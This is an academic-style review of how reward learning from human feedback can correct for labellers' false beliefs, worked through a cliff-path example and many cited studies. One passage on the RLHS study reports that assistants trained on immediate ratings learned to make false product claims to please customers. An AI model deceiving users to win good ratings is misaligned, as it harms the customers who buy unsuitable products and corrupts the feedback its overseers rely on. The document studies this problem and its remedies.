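Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the imagined policy would take the robot's $i$th action. If the highest rating is 10 and the three actions in a behaviour have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted rating is about 4.3.

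The learner starts with a broad range of guesses about the person's values and about where the person thinks each action leads. It samples both, predicts the ratings that each sample implies, and shifts its guesses towards the samples whose predictions match the actual ratings. It repeats this until the guesses stop changing much.

Gong and Zhang tested their method on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid, some of whom had "up" and "down" the wrong way round. They also ran a study with real users and influenced their beliefs by changing how a robot looked. The method recovered people's values better than methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct, which sometimes learned the opposite of what people wanted.

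The reversed controls show how that can happen. Suppose someone wants the robot in the top right corner and thinks the "down" action moves it up. In the middle of the grid, they favour "right" and "down". Someone who understands the controls and wants the robot in the bottom right corner favours the same actions. The two disagree only along the top and bottom rows, where one of them thinks "down" would run into a wall, so on a grid without edges they would give identical ratings. A learner that allows for false beliefs has to tell the two people apart using ratings from those rows and its starting guesses about which beliefs are likely.

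Gong and Zhang do not prove that the method will find the right pair of values and beliefs. Like cumulative advantage, their rating formula depends on how the robot's actions compare with what the person thinks is best. If people rate behaviour partly by its results, the learner will misinterpret some of their ratings.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first learn a person's beliefs from tasks whose goals are known, then use those beliefs to interpret behaviour in other tasks. In the cliff path example, a researcher could have the walker play a game in which each minute loses 1 point and a fall loses 100. If the walker switches paths when the cliff path saves 20 minutes, they must believe $p$ is 0.2. If they switch at the same point on a real walk, their $C$ must be 100. In simulations, this approach recovered accurate rewards from behaviour based on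 mistaken beliefs when the standard method could not. But it works only if people have the same beliefs in both settings, and its estimates would be wrong for someone who didn't take the game's points seriously.

Any estimate of a person's beliefs will be somewhat wrong, but *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives some reassurance about how much such errors matter. It includes simulations in which people underestimate how often an agent will stray off course. The error in the learned rewards stayed small when the learner's model of the person, given the right values, would have acted much as the person did. This similarity in behavior predicted the reward error better than the size of the error in the beliefs did. For example, a learner that puts the walker's $p$ at 0.18 instead of 0.2 would predict nearly all their choices correctly, and would estimate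 $C$ at 111 instead of 100.

### Why uncertain choices reveal more

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that people's values can be impossible to infer if we study only choices whose outcomes everyone knows. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly reliable test came back negative, so we can't learn from that decision how someone weighs freedom against public health. But if the traveller has symptoms and no test result, people with different values will decide differently.

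In their model, a person chooses between two actions, one of which will turn out to be correct. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let $c$ measure how bad it is to treat someone who isn't having one, and $1-c$ how bad it is to fail to treat someone who is. The doctor does best to treat whenever the chance of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor with a $c$ of 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more. A learner can find $c$ from the risk at which the doctor starts to treat.

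To estimate $c$ to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\varepsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how common cases close to the threshold are. If patients' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. If every case is clear-cut, $p_c$ is zero and no number of decisions will do.

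The result assumes that the learner and the doctor both know the true risks. This matters because choices made under uncertainty reveal more about values but also depend more on beliefs. If the doctor thinks every risk is twice as high as it is, they will treat patients once the true risk reaches 10%, and the learner will wrongly conclude that they consider a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a false alarm.

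Laidlaw and Russell do allow for some mistakes. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the information the doctor uses is specified in advance, the learner can still recover $c$ from about the same number of decisions. If it isn't, the learner can often still recover $c$, but the number of decisions needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. Both results assume that the doctor applies the threshold that works best for real patients, given the information they use. Doctors might learn that threshold by seeing what happens to the people they treat or send home. Labellers who compare options on a screen seldom see outcomes, so they have less chance to correct a mistaken sense of the risks.

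## Changing the question or informing the person who answers

Methods that infer beliefs and values together need a model of how people think. A developer may be able to avoid needing one by changing the query so that false beliefs influence the answer less. In the cliff path example, the developer could print the risk beside the route. A walker who reads that $p$ is 0.02, and accepts it, will switch routes when the cliff path saves 2 minutes. A learner that divides 2 by 0.02 then gets the correct $C$ of 100 without estimating what the walker used to believe.

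### Stating the facts

The stated risk doesn't have to be true. A developer who doesn't know how dangerous the path is can ask people to suppose that one walker in fifty falls. As long as the learner uses the same figure, it can work out $C$ and later combine $C$ with a better estimate of the risk.

But people may not accept the figure. Suppose the walker first believed that $p$ was 0.2 and, after reading 0.02, settles halfway between the two, at 0.11. They will switch at 11 minutes, and the learner will estimate $C$ at 550. The developer might then state a higher risk, 0.1, to see how much the answer changes. The walker would believe 0.15 and switch at 15 minutes. Raising the stated risk by 0.08 has moved the switching point by only 4 minutes, which suggests a $C$ of 50. Both estimates are wrong, since the true value is 100. Stating more risks wouldn't help, because the new answers would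 all fall on the same straight line.

Even people who trust the question have to fill in what it leaves out. In *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, Manski (1999) studied survey questions that give people only part of the information they would have in a real choice. He concluded that answers to such questions mix preferences with expectations about the missing information. Weber's *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* (1999) adds that any scenario a researcher describes will be incomplete, because real decisions have so much context.

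*Capturing preferences under incomplete scenarios using elicited choice probabilities* (2011) takes up Manski's suggestion to ask people how likely they would be to choose each option. Suppose a walker would take the cliff path in dry weather and the inland path in wet weather, and thinks there is a 70% chance of dry weather. If asked to pick a path without being told the weather, the walker would say "the cliff path", which hides their uncertainty. Asking how likely they would be to take the cliff path reveals it, because they would answer "70%".

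The walker's answer of 70% doesn't separate their forecast from their values, though. A learner that applied the logit model with a $\beta$ of 0.2 per minute would interpret 70% as a mild preference worth about 4 minutes, when the walker may have a strong preference in either kind of weather. To separate the two, the developer would have to ask again and specify the weather. Manski's analysis also assumes that people recognise what they don't know. Someone who takes dry weather for granted will answer "100%".

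Telling people one fact can also change what they believe about other facts. Political scientists often vary one detail of an imaginary scenario to see how it affects people's answers. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. If people are then less willing to attack it, they may be reacting to its imagined location. The experiment is valid only if every version of the scenario leaves people with the same beliefs about everything else. Dafoe and colleagues call this condition information equivalence, a term Sher and McKenzie had used for pairs of wordings.

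Dafoe and colleagues found that adding details reduced differences in beliefs about those details and closely correlated ones, but did not eliminate differences in other beliefs. For example, someone who reads the risk of falling from a cliff path may also revise their view of how slippery it is, but can still imagine a strong wind or a fine view.

Another option is to write a natural experiment into the scenario, so that something close to chance determines the detail. For example, a developer could tell labellers that a coin flip decided which of two replies would include citations. The citations would then not be evidence that one reply was more careful than the other. Dafoe and colleagues found that this approach can reduce differences across all background beliefs, although it introduces other complications. In AI training, for example, labellers would have to set aside an inference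 that might be sound when they read ordinary replies.

Researchers can also measure how much a particular belief matters by stating it to some people and not to others. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose such designs in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*. Suppose researchers describe the same short cut as a cliff path to some people and as a meadow path to others, and tell half of each group the risk of a fall. The table shows how many minutes the path would have to save before people took it.

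| Description | Risk not stated | Risk stated as 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff path | 23 | 5 |
| Meadow path | 0 | 2 |
| Difference | 23 | 3 |

When everyone has the same belief about falling, the word "cliff" adds only 3 minutes, which Acharya and colleagues call the controlled direct effect. Stating the risk removed the other 20 minutes, so those came from beliefs about falling and anything else people inferred from them. The remaining 3 minutes could come from a dislike of heights, which is a value, or from a belief that cliff paths are windy. The researchers could state the wind speed too, but they can only test beliefs they have thought of.

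### Showing people the outcome

When an option could have many consequences, it may be easier to show people what happened than to describe every risk. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with AI assistants that give advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. People normally rate such an assistant as soon as the conversation ends, so their rating depends on how well they expect the purchase to turn out, which the assistant can influence. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution will be pleased to hear that the shop has one, even if it doesn't, and training on the customer's rating rewards the false claim.

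Liang and colleagues' method simulates what the customer buys and how it turns out before asking for feedback. In their main experiments, a language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was better. The assistant could see a table of product features that the customer could not. The researchers scored each result as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and up to 1 if it was suitable, depending on the price. When the judge gave feedback immediately, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. When the judge saw some of the outcome first, satisfaction and the score both rose.

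The researchers then recruited 200 people to use the trained assistants in 10 shopping scenarios:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

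People liked the two assistants about equally until they learned whether they had bought what they needed. The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that the first ones relied on false expectations. But the participants were testing finished assistants, and a language model had supplied the training feedback, so the study doesn't directly show how much seeing outcomes first would improve human labellers' comparisons. Buyers also learned only whether the product met the stated requirement, so they could still have been wrong about whether it would last.

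Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation's errors don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by raising the customer's hopes. This is a good argument as long as the simulator isn't given the conversation, but it concerns the assistant's incentives and doesn't show that the simulated outcomes are accurate. If a simulator makes walkers fall from the cliff path 20% of the time, every labeller gets the same false impression, and adding labellers won't average it out. The developer can at least look up the simulator's probability, so a learner could divide by 0.2 instead of 0.02. This correction is much harder to make for a belief in someone's head.

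Rare outcomes are a problem even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose labellers see one simulated walk along each route, and the true risk of a fall on the cliff path is 0.02. In 98% of comparisons, the cliff walker arrives safely and 10 minutes early. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, labellers will pick the cliff path about 86% of the time. Now suppose a fall is ten times as bad, with a $C$ of 1,000. Anyone who weighed the risk would take the inland path, but the labellers' picks will barely change, because they were already rejecting nearly every walk that ended in a fall. A learner that credits these picks to the routes can't infer how bad a fall is. The learner could credit the picks to the outcomes instead, or the developer could show labellers a summary of many simulated walks. This was hardly an issue in the shopping task, where the product either had the required feature or didn't.

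### Changing how people compare

A developer can also try to change which expectations people draw on. People might count the rewards along each route, consider where it ends, or grade the decisions, and a learner that assumes the wrong method will misinterpret their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to use the method the learner assumes.

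Their participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. Most moves cost 1 point, a coin adds 1, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Everyone learned the same points, so the groups should have differed only in how they used them to compare routes. The researchers tried to steer people towards one of two measures, either the points collected along the route or the points lost through poor decisions. They did this in three ways:

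- They displayed one of the measures beside each route, with about 40 people in each group.
- They taught people to calculate one of the measures, with 10 people in each group.
- They changed only the question, with 9 people in each group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

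Displaying or teaching either measure made people's answers fit it better (p < 0.01 in each case). The researchers call the effect of changing the question relatively small, and it was statistically significant only for the question about immediate outcomes (p < 0.05). In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, another group saw the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers meant this question to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but the only significant change was that answers became more like grades for the decisions.

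The p-value overstates the evidence for rewording, because the test compared individual answers, and the 450 answers in each group came from only nine people. If answers from the same person were correlated at even 0.1, 450 of them would carry only as much information as about 76 independent answers. Checks on comprehension and attention also removed 33 of the 60 participants. In the teaching experiment, the same checks removed 9 of the 19 people in each of two groups but only 1 of the 11 in the group that learned to grade decisions, so the groups may have differed in more than what they had learned.

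When people's answers fitted the learner's assumption more closely, the learner usually produced better reward functions. But when people had learned to count points in the game, it did poorly even though their answers fitted its assumption better. The researchers attribute this to ambiguity that arises because adding a constant to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged.

Asking about immediate outcomes has an advantage for belief-correction because it discourages people from judging a route by what they expect to happen next. It might therefore reduce conflation, in which a learner rewards a promising situation as if it were valuable in itself. Asking about decision-making could make matters worse because it brings in people's beliefs about which decision was best. Marklund and Van Roy showed that a learner can't reliably recover values from such answers when those beliefs are false.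 The experiments can't show how either question works with misinformed people, since the researchers taught everyone the rules and removed those who hadn't understood them.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers ask people both to compare outcomes and to grade decisions. In their lottery example, comparing outcomes shows that winning is better than losing, and grading decisions shows that buying a ticket is a mistake.

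### Directing people's attention

People can't weigh every feature of an option at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give the example of a robot that learns to carry coffee from demonstrations by someone who largely neglects its distance from people. Their program identifies which features the demonstrations left unclear and chooses pairs of routes that differ in those features. It adds a short explanation of what the robot is uncertain about, such as its distance from people, and asks the person to focus on that when comparing the routes.

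Twelve people tried the system with and without explanations. They all had the same four aims: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. After 10 queries per task, the learned reward function was substantially better when people had seen explanations (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Explanations accounted for about 87% of the variation in scores left after removing the effects of other factors and consistent differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.867). Participants also found the queries easier and less demanding with explanations, but they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn.

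An effect this large is unlikely in ordinary use, where labellers have their own aims and the program can pick the wrong feature to name. In the study, the researchers gave participants their aims, and the explanation always named the feature that the robot needed to learn about.

The method also depends on people following the instruction completely, because after giving an explanation, the program assumes the person ignores every other feature. Suppose the explanation names distance from the person, and a labeller rejects the more distant route because it tilts the mug and might cause a spill. The program will infer that the labeller doesn't mind the robot getting close to people. This could easily happen, since one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature and another liked balancing the features. Even when simulated answers followed the explanation perfectly,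 the program quickly learned about the neglected feature but not how to weigh it against the others. When only one feature was unclear, performance peaked after a few queries and then declined.

Explanations like these don't correct any beliefs. A labeller who overestimates the chance that the robot will bump into someone will still overestimate it after reading the explanation, and may now give that mistake more weight.

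### Asking for reasons

A developer can also ask people why they chose an option. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that must pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, so colour explains the person's choices as well as size does. If the person adds "because it picks up the large box", the learner can use that reason to identify size as the feature that mattered.

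Their program uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction, $\psi$, in the space where it represents trajectories. It then splits the representation of each trajectory, $\phi(\tau)$, into a part along that direction and a remainder:

$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi + \phi_\perp(\tau)$$

In a simplified example, the two coordinates are size and redness. The trajectory with the large red box is (5, 5), the one with the small blue box is (2, 1), and the reason "larger" points along (1, 0). The parts along the reason are the sizes, 5 and 2, and the remainders are the redness values, 5 and 1. One version of the method trains the reward function to predict the choice from the difference in size and penalises it for scoring the remainders differently, so that redness stops affecting the reward.

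The researchers trained learners on tasks in which colour predicted size, then swapped the colours. In a task of picking up the larger cube, a learner trained without reasons ranked 60% of new pairs correctly, while their method, which uses reasons, ranked 82% correctly. Their method still reached about 78% when only a quarter of the training pairs had reasons. In one of the four tasks, however, it scored 86%, below the 91% for the learner trained without reasons.

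In these experiments, a program rather than people generated both the preferences and the reasons, so the reasons always named something that had really favoured the chosen option. Human reasons are less dependable. Some participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment defended choices they had never made. Asking for reasons could also change what people choose, if they start to favour options that are easy to justify.

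A reason can still reveal a false belief. If a labeller writes "I chose this reply because it's accurate", a developer can check whether it is. If the reply is wrong, the answer is evidence that the labeller values accuracy, even though they picked the less accurate reply. But Hwang and colleagues' method would treat the reason as true and train the system to represent the wrong reply as more accurate, so a developer would have to check the facts in people's reasons before using the method. Some reasons can't be checked this way. For example, "because the cliff is dangerous" leaves both $p$ and $C$ unknown.

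### When informing people becomes manipulation

All these methods are meant to change people's answers, so a developer could also use them to get the answers they want. Avoiding these methods would not leave labellers free of influence, though. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) point out in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers already instruct labellers in advance on what counts as good behaviour, and then filter out or merge disagreements. They describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation, because it measures people's judgements and also determines what a system may produce. They argue that, as survey research, it falls short of established standards, including construct validity, which is whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure.

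An instruction such as "a good reply is short" gives a labeller a value to apply, while information such as "$p$ is 0.02" lets them apply their own. A developer who wants to learn people's values should therefore prefer information to instructions, but many statements are both. "This reply contains dangerous advice" describes the reply and suggests what to think of it. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum from "non-attitudes", which contain no information about preferences, to genuine preferences. For a labeller near the non-attitude end, who has no settled view, even a plain fact may do more than correct a belief, because it may create the preference that the developer then records.

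Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limitations and showing them how it currently behaves. They distinguish truthful calibration, which uses unfiltered examples that represent the agent's actual behaviour, from manipulation, which uses selected examples, for instance to hide failures. Both can change people's answers by the same amount, so they can't be told apart by their effect. The videos in their study showed either good driving or crashes, not a representative sample of one agent's behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that selected examples can change people's answers, which is a reason to take the risk of manipulation seriously.

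The distinction between noise and a confound is clear when the developer can run the agent and sample what it does, but even a randomly chosen sample can mislead. Suppose an agent crashes on 2% of trips and each labeller watches 20 trips chosen at random. About 67% of labellers will see no crash, and 27% will see exactly one and may conclude that the agent crashes on 5% of trips. If every labeller sees a fresh sample, their errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out. If they all watch the same 20 trips, they share the same error. Developers should therefore draw a new sample for each person, which takes little extra work.

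The distinction is harder to apply to an agent that is still in training, because what matters is how it will drive afterwards, and nobody can sample that yet. A representative video from early in training may show a car that keeps drifting out of its lane. Labellers who expect the finished car to drive the same way will favour slow, safe routes, and the car may end up needlessly cautious. Dandekar and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal belief may require knowledge that nobody has. They suggest keeping labellers informed as training goes on, which should help if the agent improves gradually and the developer keeps collecting comparisons.

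For some questions, there is nothing to sample. For example, labellers may compare two proposals for regulating a new drug when nobody may know its long-term effects. Any forecast the developer presents will favour one proposal or the other. The developer can be honest about how they chose the forecast, but can't show that it is representative. Withholding forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because labellers will make their own.

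When experts disagree about a forecast, it would be better to present it to labellers as a supposition than as a fact. The developer could randomly assign each labeller one of several credible forecasts, tell them that experts disagree, and ask which proposal they would prefer if their forecast were right. If most people prefer the same proposal under every forecast, the developer doesn't need to know which forecast is correct. If their preference changes with the forecast, the data would show where, and a system trained on the data would need a forecast before it could recommend a proposal. Whoever supplies that forecast would influence the recommendation, but people could challenge the forecast, which they couldn't do if it were part of a learned reward function.

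## Whether asking brings the confound back

The beliefs that preference queries create lead to an argument against belief-correction as a whole:

1. To recover someone's values from an answer, a learner has to correct for the belief they acted on when they gave it.
2. The query changes that belief.
3. A belief that the learner measured outside the query, or assumed without measuring, is therefore the wrong one to correct for.

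The first step is hard to dispute. Experiments on menus, wording and coherence shifts support the second, although few used the kinds of options that AI labellers compare. The third applies to many existing methods. Shaheen and colleagues observe that earlier work has treated a person's beliefs about the environment as fixed, and Marklund and Van Roy's proof requires the person to use the same beliefs when imagining how each trajectory would continue. But the argument doesn't establish how large the resulting error is.

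### The cliff path when the query changes the risk

Suppose the misinformed walker, who believes that $p$ is 0.2, pictures the drop when they see the two routes side by side, and their belief rises to 0.3. The true chance of a fall is still 0.02, and their $C$ is still 100. They act on a $pC$ of 30, so they switch to the cliff path when it saves 30 minutes. The learner's estimate of $C$ depends on which risk it divides by:

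| Risk the learner divides by | Calculation | Estimated $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| The true risk (no correction) | 30 ÷ 0.02 | 1,500 |
| The walker's belief before the query | 30 ÷ 0.2 | 150 |
| The walker's belief when answering | 30 ÷ 0.3 | 100 |

Correcting with the earlier belief reduces the error from 1,400 to 50, or by about 96%. The remaining error is a confound, because if every walker pictures the drop, a million answers will only make the learner more certain that $C$ is 150.

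In general,

$$\text{estimated } C = \text{true } C \times \frac{p \text{ acted on}}{p \text{ used for the correction}}$$

Without a correction, the multiplier is 15, because the walker's original mistake made their estimate of the risk 10 times too high and the query multiplied it by another 1.5. Correcting with the earlier belief removes the factor of 10 but leaves the 1.5. So the query does bring back a confound, but in this case it is much smaller than the one the correction removed.

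The effect on decisions shrinks too. When the risk of a fall is 0.02, the walker would want any short cut that saves more than 2 minutes. A system that puts $C$ at 150 wrongly rejects only short cuts that save between 2 and 3 minutes, while one that puts it at 1,500 wrongly rejects those that save between 2 and 30.

However, correcting for an outdated belief can make the estimate worse. Suppose the comparison includes a photograph of a sturdy handrail, which lowers the walker's belief from 0.2 to the true 0.02. They now switch at 2 minutes. A learner that makes no correction gets the right $C$ of 100, while one that divides by the earlier belief of 0.2 gets 10. A developer would make this mistake by giving labellers accurate information and then correcting for what they believed before they read it. In this example, using the earlier belief gives an estimate closer in ratio to the true $C$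 only if the walker acts on a risk above about 0.063, the geometric mean of 0.02 and 0.2.

### What choices reveal when expectations can vary

The cliff path has only one unknown value, but in general a learner has to estimate a whole reward function and a continuation value, $V$. Marklund and Van Roy let $V$ depend only on a trajectory's final state. In their closing remarks, they suggest a possible extension in which a person could instead be unsure how the environment works and take into account how seeing a trajectory would update their beliefs.

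The derivation below doesn't come from their paper or any other source. It starts from their model and lets $V$ depend on the trajectory, $h$, and on the query, $q$, in which the person sees it. Let $G_r(h)$ be the total reward within the trajectory under reward function $r$. The person's choice between $h$ and $h'$ then depends on the lead

$$D = \big[G_r(h) + V(h,q)\big] - \big[G_r(h') + V(h',q)\big]$$

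Now take any other reward function, $\tilde r$, and define a new continuation value that makes up the difference:

$$\tilde V(h,q) = V(h,q) + G_r(h) - G_{\tilde r}(h)$$

Adding $G_{\tilde r}(h)$ to both sides gives

$$G_{\tilde r}(h) + \tilde V(h,q) = G_r(h) + V(h,q)$$

Different rewards can produce the same choice probabilities if expectations offset the difference, because every trajectory then keeps the same score in every query. For example, if a person scores one route at 5 and another at 8, the rewards might be 5 and 8 with neutral expectations, or 8 and 5 with expectations of −3 and 3. If expectations can vary without limit, any reward function fits any set of choices.

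This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reward functions and planners, and the remedy is again to restrict what the person might be thinking. How much a learner can recover depends on the restriction:

| What $V$ depends on | Pairs with different endings | Pairs with the same ending |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final state | The learner can recover the rewards | $V$ cancels |
| The final state, plus a shift common to both options | The shift cancels, so the learner can recover the rewards | $V$ and the shift cancel |
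| The final state and the pair as a whole | Any rewards fit | $V$ cancels |
| The particular trajectory | Any rewards fit | Any rewards fit |

A question might put a labeller in a gloomy mood, so that they expect the rest of the journey to go worse by the same amount whichever route the robot takes. This common shift lowers both scores equally and doesn't affect the choice. The walker's new belief about falling is not a common shift, because it lowers only the cliff path's score.

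If the pair as a whole changes what a person expects, the values they assign to different final states may shift by different amounts, but these shifts cancel when both trajectories end in the same state. Given enough pairs with the same ending, a learner can still recover the reward function. For instance, it could compare a trajectory that takes one step into a state with a trajectory that consists of that state alone. The value of the first minus the value of the second is exactly the reward for the step.

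This no longer works if the person draws a separate conclusion from each trajectory. Suppose two routes end at the same hut. Route A takes 10 minutes but the robot skids, while route B takes 12 minutes with no skid. The person doesn't mind the skid itself, but takes it as a sign that the robot is unsteady. They expect the rest of the trip to take 30 minutes with a steady robot and 40 with an unsteady one.

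If the person applies what they learned from the skid to both routes, the totals are 50 minutes for A and 52 for B, so they prefer A by 2. But they might reason that the robot is unsteady only if route A happens. The totals are then 50 for A and 42 for B, so they prefer B by 8. A learner that assumes the expectations cancel attributes this preference for the slower route to the skid itself, and infers that the person dislikes a skid as much as losing 10 minutes.

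How a developer presents the options may affect which kind of reasoning people use. Two recordings of the same robot are evidence about one machine, so it makes sense for people to apply what they learn about it to both. If the options are instead two forecasts, only one of which will come true, that may lead people to imagine a different robot in each.

A limit on the size of these effects would also help. If the expectations that people draw from a single trajectory never change its score by more than 1 minute, then one trajectory's lead over another with the same ending is within 2 minutes of the difference in their rewards. To set such a limit, a developer would need to measure how much queries change people's beliefs.

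### Measuring the belief during the query

A researcher could try to record the belief behind a choice by asking for it alongside the choice. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) tested whether asking changes the choice. In the experiment, pairs of students played the same game 36 times. One player chose up or down while the other chose left or right. The first player earned \$3.80 for up and left, 20 cents for down and right, and nothing otherwise. The second player earned 20 cents whenever the first earned nothing.

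Rutström and Wilcox had 40 pairs of people play a repeated game without asking them about their beliefs. In another 46 pairs, players guessed their partner's move before each round. In a further 46, they stated how likely each move was and earned up to 10 cents for accuracy. The belief questions changed play only for the player in each pair who could win \$3.80. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that a large prize attracts people more or less automatically, and that having to state a belief makes them think harder about what their partner will do.

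On the cliff path, too, one possible outcome matters far more than the rest. A walker who has to put a number on the risk may become calmer and choose differently from one who only looks at the drop. The researcher would then have accurately measured the belief behind a choice that the walker would not have made without being asked.

Asking people about their beliefs may also leave their choices unchanged but fail to capture the beliefs behind those choices. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 games with three possible moves for each player and state what they expected their opponents to do. Their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves did. According to the paper's 2004 version, people failed to make the best move given their stated beliefs in almost half of the games, and careless errors could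 not explain the mismatch. Stating beliefs had mostly insignificant effects on later moves. People seem to have seen the games differently when choosing moves than when stating beliefs.

Both experiments used games against an opponent, where people have to think about someone else's reasoning. A walker judging a path may find it easier to report the belief they are using. But Rutström and Wilcox raise a more general problem. People may be aware of leaning towards an option without being aware of the belief behind it. People asked for that belief then have to estimate it, partly from the leaning itself. Rutström and Wilcox also found that beliefs estimated from an opponent's past moves could predict people's play better than the beliefs people stated.

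If people infer their beliefs from their leanings, their reports will contain some of their values. Suppose two walkers both act on a risk of 0.3, but one has a $C$ of 100 and the other a $C$ of 200. The second feels a stronger pull towards the inland path, concludes that they must think the cliff is very dangerous, and reports 0.4. The learner divides 60 by 0.4 and estimates the second walker's $C$ at 150, so it underestimates the difference between the two walkers.

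The closest thing to a direct test of correcting for beliefs collected in the query comes from health economics. Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson (2009), in *Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research*, analysed a survey in which US adults chose between two health programmes or neither. Each programme offered a blood test, and treatment if necessary, to reduce the risk of a particular illness. Its description gave the age at which the illness would begin. A man whose relatives developed heart disease at 50 might read that his own would start at 70 but still answer as if the programme would begin to help him at 50.

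Right after each choice, the researchers asked people when they expected each programme to start benefiting them. They then estimated what people would pay to reduce their risk, with and without a correction for disagreement with the description. For a 60-year-old facing a long, fatal illness that would begin immediately, the correction raised the estimate from less than \$1 to \$6.93 for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. For illnesses 20 years away, it lowered nearly all the estimates.

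These differences show that beliefs about the options can greatly affect an estimate of value, but not that the corrected figures are right. The correction lets the weights in the choice model vary with how much a person disagrees with a description. If people who disagree also care less about their future health, the correction attributes some of that difference in values to belief. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the reported beliefs and people's willingness to pay may share causes. The wording of the question adds to the problem. The researchers asked when people would begin to "value highly" the benefits and treat the answers as showing when people expected the benefits to start, but someone could expect benefits at 50 and not care much about them until 60.

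Cameron and colleagues also asked people about their risk of each illness before the choices, so their survey recorded beliefs before and after choosing, but about different things. Shaheen and colleagues measured the same belief twice, but both times before the comparisons, and they didn't estimate reward functions from the answers. No published study appears to have measured the same belief before and during a preference query and then compared the values a learner would infer using each measurement.

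### Treating what remains as noise

Without that measurement, a developer might reasonably decide the remaining error is too small to worry about. Using an outdated belief still removed 96% of the error on the cliff path, and a developer doesn't need a perfect estimate of someone's values if an imperfect one leads to the same decisions nearly every time.

Zolnouri and Cayci provide some theoretical support. Their bound on the error in a learned reward function depends on the average error in the learner's beliefs along each trajectory, so those beliefs don't have to be accurate at every step. If a similar bound applied to a labeller's beliefs, a query that made someone misjudge one step in fifty would produce an average error only a fiftieth as large as the error at that step.

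The same query can also affect people in opposite ways. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people demonstrated movements for a robot after reading that it was uncertain about its distance to a laptop. Some thought they should show it how to keep a safe working distance and moved it closer to the laptop than they had without the explanation. Others thought it should stay as far away as possible and left more room. If a learner pooled the demonstrations, these effects would partly cancel.

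But a household robot may learn from only one owner, with no other people's interpretations to cancel out that owner's. Even across many people, interpretations may not cancel out, because a picture of a steep drop probably alarms more people than it reassures. Averaging along the trajectory also helps little if people misjudge the step that decides their choice, as they do on the cliff path.

The main weakness of this position is that nobody knows how large the effect is. The increase from 0.2 to 0.3 was only an example. If a query multiplied the perceived risk by 1.1, most developers could ignore the effect, but a factor of 5 would lead the learner to estimate $C$ at 500 even after correcting with the earlier belief. Ignoring the effect seems safest when the important facts are on the screen and a system will use the answers only for similar choices. It is much riskier when the options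 include vivid but rare dangers, or when the system will use the learned rewards to plan far ahead.

### Building the query into the model

If a query's effect on belief depends on what the options contain, the learner has to account for that effect, and developers could extend some existing models to do so. Lang and Forré define a belief as what a person forms from an observation, but leave open what counts as an observation. A developer could treat both replies together as one observation, so that a labeller's beliefs about one reply could depend on the other.

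Merker and colleagues replace the logit model's single $\beta$ with a separate value for each feature in each query, so a person can be sensitive to distance in one comparison and to the tilt of a mug in the next. A similar model could give each query its own effect on people's beliefs.

The difficulty is knowing what values to use. Merker and colleagues' program sets them before asking the question, on the assumption that the person will attend to the feature it names. Lang and Forré's basic theory assumes that the learner knows everything about how a person arrives at their feedback except their values. Estimating all of this from the answers would bring back the ambiguity that arises when $V$ can vary freely.

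A wrong model of how a query affects beliefs can be worse than no model. Suppose a learner assumes that comparing routes raises the walker's perceived risk by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, when it has no effect. The walker still acts on a belief of 0.2 and switches at 20 minutes. The learner divides 20 by 0.3 and estimates $C$ at 67. Dividing by the earlier belief of 0.2 would have given the correct value, 100.

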